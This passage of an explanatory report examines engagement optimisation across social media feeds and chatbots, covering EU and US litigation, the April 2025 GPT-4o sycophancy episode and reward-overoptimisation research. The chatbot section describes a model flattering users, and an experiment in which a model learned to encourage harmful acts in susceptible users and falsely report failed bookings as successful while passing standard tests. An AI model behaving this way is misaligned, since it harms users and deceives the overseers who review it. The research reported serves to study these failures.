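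Morgan also notes that in an earlier case against X, the Commission took about seventeen months to go from preliminary findings to a final decision. At that pace, TikTok would face a decision on addictive design in July 2027 and one on rabbit holes in April 2028, before any appeals. He therefore sees the findings largely as an opening offer in a negotiation, in which a company might agree to change its design to avoid years of litigation.

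In September 2026, the Commission proposed a KIDS Act that would forbid platforms from relying solely on engagement signals to recommend content to children. Officials said their TikTok investigation directly inspired this rule. The word "solely" might leave the rule with little effect, because Cunningham and colleagues found that most large platforms already mix quality scores into their rankings. A platform could comply by adding one more score with a tiny weight.

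### The Los Angeles verdict

A 20-year-old Californian, called K.G.M. by the court and Kaley by her lawyers, brought the first individual claim to reach a jury. She testified that she started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine, was on social media "all day long" as a child, and began to suffer from anxiety and depression at ten. She sued Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap, the maker of Snapchat, but TikTok and Snap settled before the trial.

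On 25 March 2026, after more than 40 hours of deliberation, the jury decided in her favour by 10 votes to 2 on every count. According to IBTimes UK's *Meta and YouTube Found Guilty of Child Addiction, Jury Awards $6M*, the features at issue included infinite scroll, autoplay, beauty filters and algorithmic recommendations. The jury awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages. Meta's share was 70%, or $4.2 million, and Google's was $1.8 million.

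Accounts of the verdict's legal basis differ. IBTimes UK reported that the jury found a "design defect", a term from product liability. Huamani and Ortutay's *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable in landmark social media addiction trial* reported that the jury found both companies negligent in designing or operating their platforms, and that this negligence was a substantial factor in causing harm. Law360's *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In ‘Addiction’ Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026) mentions a failure to warn of the risks. Negligence concerns whether a company took reasonable care, so a company can be negligent for failing to warn of a risk even if it could not have designed the product better.

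A judge refused on 9 June to overturn the verdict, as MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reported. Meta and Google have both appealed.

The verdict is evidence about one person. Civil jurors decide whether a claim is more likely true than not, and in California nine of twelve votes are enough. A "substantial factor" must be more than trivial but need not be the main cause. The jury also considered several features together, and it didn't have to decide whether Kaley would have been healthier if Instagram had kept its endless scroll but ranked posts by something other than engagement. The case therefore supports the claim that careless design can contribute to serious harm to a child, but it provides little evidence of how much of that harm comes from optimising engagement or how many other children it affects.

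### What the companies answer

Meta's main defence was that Kaley's problems had other causes. According to Ranked Brief (2026), its lawyers pointed to emotional and physical abuse in her childhood. Ranked Brief also reports, crediting NBC News, that YouTube's lawyer told jurors her medical records never mentioned an addiction to YouTube. After the verdict, Meta said that teenagers' mental health "is profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app".

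Other causes don't rule out that the apps contributed. A child who is unhappy at home may spend more time online, which may make things worse. But this also makes the case hard to judge, because nobody can observe the same child growing up without Instagram, and heavy use could just as easily be a result of distress as a cause of it. The lack of any mention in the medical records counts somewhat against her claim about YouTube, though doctors have no standard diagnosis of social media addiction to record. Bloomberg Government's *Meta, Google Found Liable in First Social Media Addiction Trial* (2026) took the nine days of deliberation as a sign of how hard it is to say how far social media is to blame.

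Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, disputed the word "addiction", testifying that problematic use is real but differs from clinical addiction. That distinction leaves open whether compulsive use is common on Instagram. Google objected to YouTube being classed as social media and called it a streaming platform, which has little bearing on whether autoplay keeps children watching.

The companies also rely on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, an American law that shields platforms from claims over what their users post. The plaintiffs try to avoid it by suing over design instead of content. Critics can reply that the two are hard to separate, because an endless scroll of dull videos would be unlikely to hold people's attention. The EU's rabbit-hole case has a similar problem. The Commission accepts that each video is legal, but its objection to showing hundreds of them in a row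 still depends on their subject, since it would have no reason to object if they were about woodwork.

In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court treated a platform's choice of which posts to display as expression protected by the First Amendment. It expressly left open whether that protection covers feeds that respond only to how users behave, without regard to any content standards. If later courts give such feeds less protection, a company that ranks purely by predicted engagement could have a weaker free-speech defence than one that also applies its own quality scores.

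### Meta's settlement with the states

Nearly every American state had also sued social media companies over harm to children. On 26 August 2026 Meta settled most of the cases against it, ending an ongoing trial. The reported totals vary. PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) reported $17 billion for 47 states, and TechCentral.ie reported nearly $16.7 billion. A Reuters report in The Standard (2026), a Hong Kong newspaper, gave up to $18 billion over ten years.

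The lower two figures are probably the same number, rounded differently. The highest is a maximum, and Reuters elsewhere described it as covering nearly every state and territory, so it may include agreements that the lower figures exclude. Meta will owe $5 billion of the total only if YouTube, TikTok and Snap reach similar agreements with the states. If the lower figures also include that $5 billion, the payment that doesn't depend on other companies is about $12–13 billion.

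Even at its maximum, the settlement would average only $1.8 billion a year. That is less than 1% of Meta's annual revenue, which is about €200 billion based on TechCentral.ie's estimate that a fine of 6% of turnover could exceed €12 billion. The product changes may therefore matter more than the money. For teenagers, they include a hard cap on daily time, no notifications during school hours and limits on the display of like counts.

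Users can't simply dismiss a hard cap, as they can the reminders that the EU criticised. The cap also reduces what Meta can gain from making Reels harder to leave, since a teenager who has reached the limit can't watch any more. Below the limit, Meta's incentive is unchanged. The ban on school-hours notifications removes one prompt to open the app, and hiding like counts gives users less reason to keep checking their posts. Kaley testified that as a child she had traded likes with strangers because a high count made her look popular. None of these three terms changes what the feed optimises.

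The cap also depends on Meta knowing which users are teenagers, and Zuckerberg acknowledged at the trial that a "meaningful number of people" lie about their age. China's limits on gaming had no measurable effect on heavy play across all accounts, which is a reason for caution about the cap. Teenagers could also move to another app when their time runs out, which may be why the states tied part of the payment to agreements with Meta's rivals.

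A settlement ends a dispute without anyone ruling on the facts. Meta may have paid because its lawyers thought the evidence against it was strong, or because it wanted to avoid even a small chance of a much larger loss.

New Mexico and Florida did not join the deal. New Mexico has won more than $940 million from Meta over the sexual exploitation of children, and $25 billion over misleading statements to consumers in a case about privacy and hate speech. So neither sum is evidence about engagement ranking. Florida's lawsuit over harm to children continues.

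### The trials that ended early

Lawyers and judges use a few test cases to learn how juries react to a type of claim before they deal with the remaining cases. Kaley's case was the first of more than 3,300 such lawsuits in California's state courts. Most of the cases due to follow it have ended without a verdict.

| Test case in 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Kaley, March | $6 million verdict against Meta and Google, under appeal |
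| Kentucky school district, June | Settled with all the companies, for $27 million in total |
| Second individual trial date, July | Plaintiff settled with TikTok, Snap and YouTube and dropped the claims against Meta |
| Third selected teenager, August | Plaintiff settled with TikTok and dropped the other claims |
| Two teenagers, S.J. and K.D.B., October | Settled with all four companies |

The last of these would have been Snap's first trial. The plaintiffs said that features such as autoplay and infinite scroll caused compulsive habits that led to depression and eating disorders. Meta settled with K.D.B. two days after jury selection began, according to The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial*. Snap settled on 2 November, before its chief executive could testify, according to CNA's *Snap settles with two teens during trial*. The terms are secret. A lawyer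 for the plaintiffs said the jury would have found the companies' conduct reprehensible, according to CBS News' *Snap reaches settlement in social media addiction lawsuit ahead of trial*. Snap said only that both sides were pleased to have resolved the matter.

The settlements may mean that the companies didn't expect to win easily, but two plaintiffs also gave up their claims against Meta, which suggests that not every case was strong. Losing 3,300 cases at $6 million each would cost nearly $20 billion, so the companies have a reason to settle before other juries can award damages.

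TikTok still faces lawsuits from most of the states that sued it. In September it agreed to pay Alabama up to $300 million if a majority of states accept similar terms. The EU officials who briefed Martin said the agreement covers the recommender in less depth than their own case does.

More than 1,000 school districts have sued as well, and courts have chosen the Charleston and Tucson cases for the next trials. The districts want compensation for what they spent dealing with the effects of social media on their students. They will need evidence about many children, so the average effect of the apps will matter more than it did in Kaley's case.

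## Chatbots: training on user approval

Unlike a social media feed, which selects existing posts, a chatbot writes its own replies, and developers shape those replies partly by training it on people's approval. Approval, like watch time, is easy to collect but only partly reflects whether people got what they needed. In April 2025 OpenAI gave user approval more weight in training ChatGPT, and the new version flattered people so heavily that the company withdrew it within days.

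### How approval becomes a target

A developer starts with a language model that has learned to predict text and trains it on examples of good replies. In the next stage, called reinforcement learning, the model writes replies to a prompt, a scoring system rates them, and training makes replies like the higher-rated ones more likely. People can't rate every reply, so developers usually pay them to compare some pairs of replies and train a second model, the reward model, to predict which reply a person would prefer. Users supply more ratings for free when they click thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

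Someone who asks whether to leave a job and open a café knows at once whether the reply is pleasant, but may need a year to find out whether the advice was good. People also tend to approve of replies that agree with them, and they can't rate a reply lower for an error they don't notice.

A thumbs-up is closer to a stated preference than watch time is, because the user is deliberately giving an opinion. It resembles the item-level surveys that some feeds use to correct for engagement, so the chatbot case also tests whether asking people about single items is enough.

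### The April 2025 update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company combines several reward signals, such as whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe and whether users like it. The April update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. This and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding back sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement).

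An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores a candid reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the approval signal scores them 0.5 and 0.8. If approval makes up 20% of the total, the candid reply wins by 0.74 to 0.64. At 50%, the flattering reply wins by 0.70 to 0.65. Even though the scores from each signal stay the same, the order flips once approval exceeds 40% of the total.

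The updated model praised people's ideas regardless of merit. When one user jokingly proposed a café serving soggy cereal, it replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI acknowledged more serious problems too, including validating doubts, fuelling anger and encouraging impulsive actions.

The update did well in OpenAI's automatic tests, but none of the ones the company required before a launch measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the update in an A/B test liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company overruled them because of the users' response.

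*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) gives a more critical account, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers had produced many candidate versions, and one they called HH stood out in the A/B test because users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back daily. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy. But three employees told the reporters that, before the launch, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss the problem.

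OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. It changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. It later added tests for sycophancy to its launch process and committed to blocking launches over a model's behaviour even when A/B test results look good.

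The rollback didn't remove the problem. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the last couple of updates had been too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included the March version OpenAI had returned to. The company kept that version because it was better than earlier ones at mathematics, science and coding. In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5, a less flattering model, the default. Psychiatrists at Stanford and the non-profit Common Sense Media found it better at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over long conversations.

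Some users found GPT-5 cold and said they had lost a friend. They protested again when OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o on 13 February 2026. By then only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users chose GPT-4o on a given day, which Fortune (2026) estimated at about 100,000 people. The protests show that users were attached to the chatbot, but, as in the two-selves model, this doesn't show whether it was good for them.

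### Time spent and daily return

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) said that the company doesn't measure success by time spent or clicks, and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. It also said that OpenAI does track whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, as evidence that ChatGPT is useful.

Two months later, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" over competition, according to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. He told staff that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. An attached memo set a goal of 5% more daily active users by the end of the year.

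The memo doesn't contradict the August post, because a company can ignore how long people spend using its chatbot and still pursue retention. But it weakens the post's reassurance, since people return to a chatbot that flatters them as well as to one that is useful. Return rates can also influence a model's behaviour even if the company doesn't train the model on them. If the company trains several versions and releases the one that brings the most people back, it selects for whatever made them return.

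Eight American states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. According to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge as 8 states allege ChatGPT harms* (2026), they allege that ChatGPT is agreeable and engaging by design, in ways that can reinforce dangerous beliefs. Arizona's attorney general went further in a press release quoted in RadarOnline's *OpenAI Hit With Lawsuit From 8 States Accusing ChatGPT of 'Coaching' Children* (2026), accusing the company of engineering ChatGPT to maximise compulsive use among minors. No court has ruled on these claims. The HH episode supports the first allegation better than the second, because it shows that OpenAI chose a version partly for its return rate, but not that it set out to make children use ChatGPT compulsively.

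Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* reports that OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to parental controls and break reminders. Users could dismiss the reminder OpenAI introduced in August 2025 by clicking "Keep chatting", as easily as they could dismiss the TikTok tools that the European Commission has criticised.

### Measuring over-optimisation in the laboratory

In the models of feeds and apps, raising a proxy helps at first and later does harm. Researchers can rarely observe this full rise and fall on a live product, but they can with a chatbot. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) did so in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using language models from the GPT-3 generation, which have since been superseded.

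The researchers used one large reward model in place of human judgement and called its scores "gold". They trained smaller reward models, or proxies, on its choices between pairs of replies, then optimised a chatbot against one proxy and checked the gold score during optimisation. In the simplest method, best-of-n, the chatbot writes n replies and the proxy selects the one it scores highest, so a larger n means stronger optimisation.

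The gold score R followed a simple formula:

R = d(α − βd)

Here d measures how far the selected replies have moved from the chatbot's original ones. It is the square root of the KL divergence, which for best-of-n equals log n − (n − 1)/n. The constant α sets the early gain, and β sets how quickly over-optimisation reduces it. Both depend on the proxy's size and training data. The table uses invented values, α = 1 and β = 0.25.

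| Replies to choose from (n) | Distance (d) | Gold score (R) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The researchers chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested its predictions up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, the best fit was R = d(α − β log d), which also rises and then falls. Larger proxies and more training data gave higher gold scores and less over-optimisation. Penalising movement away from the original chatbot had much the same effect as stopping training early.

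Regressional Goodhart with normally distributed noise can't explain the fall, so Gao and colleagues conclude that either the noise has a different distribution or another Goodhart mechanism is involved.

Later researchers found the pattern in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. Correcting for the known preference for longer replies didn't remove the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

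The newest work asks how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons in the training data and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Once K exceeds about log M, further optimisation gains nothing and risks exploiting the proxy's errors. Data helps slowly. Going from 10,000 comparisons to 100 million doubles log M, which raises the maximum gain by only about 41%.

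In the experiments by Gao and colleagues and by Aouad and colleagues, the same judge labels the data and defines success, apart from some random noise in the labels. Their results show how inaccurately a reward model can predict its raters' preferences. GPT-4o had the further problem that users' ratings favoured flattery. More thumbs-up data would have improved the prediction of users' approval, but approval would have remained just as poor a measure of whether the answers helped them.

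### Flattering only those who respond to it

Five months before the GPT-4o update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) examined what happens when some users reward harmful replies. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already been through safety training. In each round, it talked to users simulated by other language models, which rated the conversations. The researchers then trained it on the best-rated and worst-rated conversations before the next round.

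| Situation | What earned approval | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| A user in a therapy-style chat wants to take drugs, steal or be violent | Support for the wish | To encourage it |
| A booking tool fails where the user can't see it | No mention of the error | To claim success, or cast doubt on the trip |
| A user wonders whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | A pleasant experience after trying it | To leave out the risks |
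| A user asks a political question | Agreement | To agree strongly, however extreme the view |

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds. The researchers had written the simulated users to reward them, so the result shows that training on user approval can quickly override a model's safety training, but not how often real people would rate these behaviours highly.

The researchers then made the therapy-style chats more realistic. Only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, and those users' background notes hinted that they were gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and gave everyone else appropriate advice. It did so even when the notes didn't describe the susceptible users as gullible, as long as something in the notes distinguished them from other users.

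Such targeting is hard to detect. If a model misbehaves with only 2% of users, a reviewer who reads 50 random conversations has a 36% chance of seeing none with those users. The model scored the same on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity as it did before training. An A/B test would also miss the problem, because the affected users give high ratings.

The remedies worked only partly. Mixing in ordinary safety data, even when it made up three-quarters of the total, barely reduced the harmful encouragement but improved the test scores. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped more. In the booking task, however, this led the chatbot to stop lying about successful bookings and steer users away from booking instead.

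The GPT-4o episode has since confirmed with real users that training on approval can teach a chatbot to flatter, but not that it can teach one to target particular users. OpenAI did find that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations sometimes made sycophancy worse, and such a memory could supply the kind of cue that the model in the experiments used. Those experiments were also limited to rewarding one or two exchanges at a time. Attempts with up to ten were unstable and did not significantly increase harm, so they offer no evidence that a model will learn to cultivate dependence over weeks.

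### Companions, heavy use and loneliness

Many people now use chatbots for company. Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed 15,925 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries between May and August 2026. In the median country, 33% had used AI as a companion or friend and 68% had asked it for advice, according to Pplware's *Amigos reais ou virtuais?* Among daily users of AI, 50% had used it for companionship. In the United States, 27% of adults who use the internet have significant emotional or social ties with AI, according to Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026).

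After adjusting for other factors, Gallup found that young people who used AI for companionship had about 70% higher odds of reporting high loneliness. If 25% of the others reported high loneliness, about 36% of companion users would. The researchers can't tell whether lonely people seek out chatbots, chatbots make people lonelier, or something else explains both. Infobae's *Un tercio de los jóvenes de 15 a 22 años usa chatbots* (2026) notes that they also relied on non-random online samples in 14 of the countries. Chatbots don't seem to have replaced friends altogether, since 93% had a friend they saw in person.

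Other studies have the same difficulty separating cause from effect. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for a month, and those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. But people who were already struggling may have used it more. In a study of Americans aged 18 to 24, those who had consulted a chatbot about their mental health were more likely to have significant depression or anxiety, but this could be because people seek help when they feel ill. PhillyVoice's *Young adults who use AI for mental health are more likely to* (2026) reported that they were also more likely to turn to friends or family.

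The number of severe cases is uncertain. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.07% of users, or 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment. Some of these people would have been ill without ChatGPT, so the estimate measures how many vulnerable people a flattering model could reach, not how many it harmed.

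### Where chatbots differ from feeds

A feed funded by advertising earns more when people scroll for longer. A ChatGPT subscriber pays the same fee for ten messages as for a thousand, and OpenAI pays for the computing power each message uses. OpenAI therefore has much less reason to prolong conversations, but it still has reason to keep people coming back. It also planned to earn money from advertising, though Fortune (2025) reported that it delayed those plans in December 2025 to concentrate on improving ChatGPT.

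Some of a chatbot's work also has results that a computer can check. A program passes or fails its tests regardless of whether the chatbot praises the user, so developers can train on the result instead of on approval. Much everyday use has no such check. According to *What ChatGPT Users Want*, practical guidance and writing each made up about 28% of requests, and by July 2025 roughly 73% of messages probably had nothing to do with work. Even a checkable result doesn't help if training uses only the user's rating, as the false booking confirmations showed.

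A chatbot is easier to over-optimise than a feed because it can write the exact reply that one person will approve of, using what that person has just revealed. A feed can show only what somebody has already made, and Facebook's angriest posts depended on publishers and parties choosing to write them. But a chatbot's developer can also correct it faster. OpenAI softened ChatGPT's flattery on a Sunday night by editing its instructions, whereas Facebook has to wait for publishers and parties to adapt after it changes its ranking formula.

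## How much use is unwanted: experiments that limit or remove the product

Companies that optimise engagement can argue that nobody forces people to use their products. Someone who opens TikTok ten times a day could do something else each time, so the videos are presumably worth more to them than the alternatives. This revealed-preference argument deserves weight, because people usually know their own lives better than a researcher or a regulator does. It can also be tested, because people who want all the time they spend on an app shouldn't pay for help to spend less, and they shouldn't usually feel better after leaving it.

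### Four meanings of addiction

Critics often answer this defence by calling the products addictive, a word with at least four meanings.

| Meaning | Example | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy use | A retired man watches YouTube for four hours a day and enjoys it | Screen-time records |
| Habit | A month of daily Instagram makes the next month without it harder | Use stays lower after a temporary cut |
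| Use against one's own considered wish | A student plans to scroll for 20 minutes and stays for two hours, night after night | People ask for limits and overshoot their plans |
| Clinical disorder | Someone can't stop even as the app costs them their job | A diagnosis |

Compulsive use, meaning use that goes against a person's own considered wish, contradicts the revealed-preference defence most directly. Heavy use and habit are compatible with that defence. A clinical disorder would also contradict it, but Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) note in the policy brief *Digital addiction* that the main American diagnostic manual recognises gambling disorder and not social media addiction. The World Health Organization's gaming disorder covers only games.

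Questionnaires tend to mix these meanings. For *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song surveyed 1,933 American adults in 2020. Of these, 84% often or always had at least one sign of moderate addiction, such as checking their phone on waking, and 41% had at least one sign of severe addiction, such as losing sleep. Yet 42% thought they used their phone the right amount, and only 19% said it made their life worse. *Self-Control in Cyberspace* (2019) separates a small group whose use causes distress or disrupts their lives from a much larger group with everyday self-control problems. In one survey it cites, 64% of smartphone users felt they overused their devices.

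*Before You Scroll Again* (2026) cites a finding that more than half of social media sessions conflict with another important goal. This is weaker evidence of compulsive use than it sounds, because a long talk with a friend can also conflict with homework.

### Rational habits and broken plans

Habit alone doesn't show that anything has gone wrong. The economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy argued in 1988 that a perfectly rational person could become addicted. In their model, using a product today makes the person want it more tomorrow, but they foresee this and decide it is worth it overall, as someone might when learning the piano.

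In models of limited self-control, people plan one thing and then do another. *Digital Addiction* combines habit and self-control in one model. A person's use x in each period adds to a habit stock s, part of which carries over:

next period's s = ρ × (s + x)

The larger the stock, the more appealing further use becomes. When planning ahead, the person values use at u(x, s). In the moment, they choose as if it were worth

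u(x, s) + γx

where γ is the strength of temptation. If γ is zero and people take full account of their habits, the model reduces to Becker and Murphy's.

The two accounts make different predictions. Suppose a company offers to pay someone to scroll less next month. A rational addict starts cutting down now, because a weaker habit will make next month's cut easier. But they have no use for a lock on their own phone, while someone who expects to give in to temptation may want one.

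### Paying people to scroll less and letting them lock themselves out

The experiment ran from March to July 2020. An app on participants' Android phones recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. This use averaged 153 minutes a day. The researchers randomly chose a quarter of participants for a bonus of $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. In a separate draw, 60% got a feature that let them set daily time limits for each app. Changes to the limits took effect only the next day.

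The bonus cut use by 56 minutes a day while it lasted. After the payments ended, participants in the bonus group still used the apps less than the others, which is evidence of habit. The difference was 19 minutes a day in the first three weeks and 12 minutes a day in the next three.

The limits participants set on their own use cut it by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. Participants were not paid to set them, but 89% set limits that would have reduced their earlier use, and 78% still had such limits in the final three weeks. On average, they would give up $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks. Anyone who treats people's choices as evidence of what they want must also explain why so many chose to restrict their own access.

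Participants also did not behave like rational addicts. Those due to get the bonus knew about it three weeks ahead and correctly predicted that its effects would outlast the payments. But before the bonus began, they cut their use by only about 12% as much as the model predicts for people who fully act on that knowledge.

Participants who had neither the bonus nor the limits underestimated their future use by about six minutes a day, or 4%, even though the researchers had just reminded them of their recent use. In Kleinberg and colleagues' two-selves model, an app can leave someone worse off than having no app only if they misjudge how strongly it will tempt them, and these adults misjudged it slightly.

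### How 24 minutes became 31%

*Digital Addiction* attributes 31% of use to self-control problems, about twice the 16% reduction that the limits produced. The larger figure comes from three steps:

1. In the first three weeks, the limits reduced use by 24.3 minutes a day. The researchers assume that this is the whole direct effect of temptation.
2. The way the bonus effect faded shows how strongly habit carries over. One minute less a day in one three-week period leads to 0.34 minutes less in the next, 0.10 in the one after, and so on, for a total of 0.49.
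3. In the long run, then, the total reduction is the direct effect plus 0.49 times itself: total = 24.3 + 0.49 × total. Solving this gives 24.3/0.51, or about 48 minutes, which is 31% of 153.

Unlike the measured 16%, the 31% depends on the model, and one result fits the model badly. If weaker habits doubled the effect over time, the reduction from the limits should have grown during the experiment, but it shrank slightly. The researchers acknowledge this and suggest that people may have lost some motivation to use the limits.

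Other features of the experiment bias the estimate in both directions. Most participants could extend a limit once they reached it, so the limits probably didn't remove all temptation. But about 12 of the 22 minutes saved went to other apps on the same phone, so the limits freed only about 10 minutes. The six products included web browsers, which people also use for work and shopping, but not TikTok. The results also come from volunteers early in the pandemic, before short videos spread to most platforms.

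The effect varies widely around the average. By the model's estimate, self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day for roughly a quarter of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. The revealed-preference defence may therefore be nearly right about the first group but badly wrong about the second.

Allcott and colleagues also estimated users' loss from the unwanted time in dollars. A payment of $2.50 an hour cut use by 56 minutes a day, so a cut of 24.3 minutes would take about $1.09 an hour. The loss rises from almost nothing for the first unwanted minute to that full rate for the last, so the average loss is half the rate. That comes to about 22 cents a day, or $4.62 over three weeks. Across 254 million American users, the total is about $20 billion a year. They compared this with estimates that single platforms provide Americans with benefits worth between $50 billion and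 more than $300 billion a year, so people can use a product more than they would like and still gain from having it.

Only 5% of people in the sample already used an app to limit their use, which is odd if unwanted use is so common. The others may not have known about such apps, or may have found them too weak. Apple's built-in limits are easy to ignore, and *SwitchTube* (2026) cites research showing that stricter tools generally reduce screen time more. But people may abandon a limit they can never relax. As a compromise, the experiment let some participants extend a limit only after a wait of a few minutes, by which time the temptation may have passed.

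### Leaving Facebook and Instagram

Other experiments removed a platform altogether. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) asked 2,743 Facebook users how much money they would need to leave the site for four weeks. They then randomly chose some users to leave before the 2018 American midterm elections. Leaving freed about an hour a day, part of which people spent watching television alone and seeing friends and family. Their well-being rose slightly, by 0.09 standard deviations. They also knew less about the news and held less polarised political views.

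Many people who were paid to leave Facebook for a month kept using it less after the payments stopped. *Are We Better Off with Less Social Media?*, in Chicago Policy Review, reports that they asked for 14% less money to leave again. Perhaps they had missed Facebook less than they expected, or perhaps the habit had weakened. Either way, the price they first named overstated what Facebook was worth to them after a month away.

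The largest study of this kind took place before the 2020 presidential election, as part of the same partnership with Meta that tested chronological feeds. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports on 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. A random 27% of them got $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks. The rest got $25 to stay off for the first week only, so both groups experienced leaving.

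| | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement in mood, in standard deviations | 0.060 | 0.041 |
| New position of a person who started in the middle (50th percentile) | 52.4 | 51.6 |
| Daily time removed from the platform | 37 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Change in total time on phone apps | 9 minutes less | No detectable change |

The researchers measured mood by combining how often people said they felt happy, depressed and anxious. The improvement was about a fifth of what the average psychological treatment achieves. For Instagram, the improvement was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for the many other outcomes they had tested.

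The study excluded anyone who wanted more than $25 a week to leave the platforms, so it probably left out the people who value them most. Fewer than 1% of those invited completed it.

The political results appeared separately in Allcott, Gentzkow and Mason (2024), *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*. Leaving Facebook didn't significantly change an overall measure of people's knowledge. A secondary analysis suggested that people who left knew less general news but may also have believed less misinformation. This time, leaving had no clear effect on polarisation.

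A French team ran a similar experiment during the country's 2022 presidential election. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* combines its result with those of earlier studies and estimates that leaving Facebook raises well-being by 0.05 standard deviations. The experiments show a small average benefit across elections and countries, and several also find that people become less up to date with the news.

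### Leaving alone and leaving together

People in these studies left while their friends stayed. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2024) examines what would happen if everyone left. Its 2023 experiment with American college students included 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users. The students' answers could affect real payments, which gave them a reason to answer honestly.

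University students who used TikTok wanted an average of $55 to leave it for four weeks while everyone else stayed, and those who used Instagram wanted $47. But the average TikTok user would pay $24, and the average Instagram user $6, for a four-week break that included all participating students at their university. About 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users put a negative value on having the platform around.

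These answers are consistent, though they look contradictory. Suppose Maya would value her happiness at $0 if nobody at her university used TikTok. The other values are invented.

| | Everyone else uses TikTok | Nobody else uses TikTok |
|---|---|---|
| Maya uses TikTok | −$20 | |
| Maya doesn't use TikTok | −$70 | $0 |

If only Maya quits TikTok, she misses jokes, plans and gossip and falls from −$20 to −$70, so she would need at least $50 to quit. If everyone quits, she rises to $0, so she would pay up to $20 for that to happen. An economist who asks only how much she would need to quit by herself records a benefit of $50. For a university of 1,000 students like Maya, that adds up to a benefit of $50,000, when TikTok actually leaves them $20,000 worse off.

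Maya has perfect self-control and makes no mistake, but her choice shows only that she prefers using TikTok to being left out, not that she is better off because TikTok exists. The estimates of large benefits from social media mostly rest on how much people would have to be paid to quit while others stay, so they may count some of the harm of being left out as a benefit.

Fear of missing out was the most common reason students gave for staying on a platform they wished did not exist. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) reports that 40% of such TikTok users and 76% of such Instagram users gave it as their main reason.

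The researchers ran the same experiment on map apps to check whether the students just disliked technology companies or other people's phone habits. Students put a clearly positive value on having map apps, so a general dislike of technology is an unlikely explanation, though a particular dislike of TikTok remains possible.

The exact amounts are less certain than the pattern. Only 57% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users who started the survey agreed to take part in the deactivation study, and those who refused may value the platforms more. The Instagram participants also thought there was only about a 45% chance that a mass break would happen. When asked directly, only 33% of TikTok users said they would prefer a world without the platform, although 60% put a negative value on it. A month's break for the whole university may appeal to people who wouldn't want TikTok to disappear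 permanently.

### The dispute over teenagers

Nearly everyone in these experiments was an adult, but the public argument is mostly about teenagers. The psychologists Jean Twenge, in *iGen* (2017), and Jonathan Haidt, in *The Anxious Generation* (2024), argue that smartphones and social media are a major cause of the rise in teenage depression and anxiety since the early 2010s. They point to the timing, the sharper rise among girls, and surveys in which heavy users are unhappier. They also suggest plausible causes, including lost sleep, less time with friends in person and constant comparison with others.

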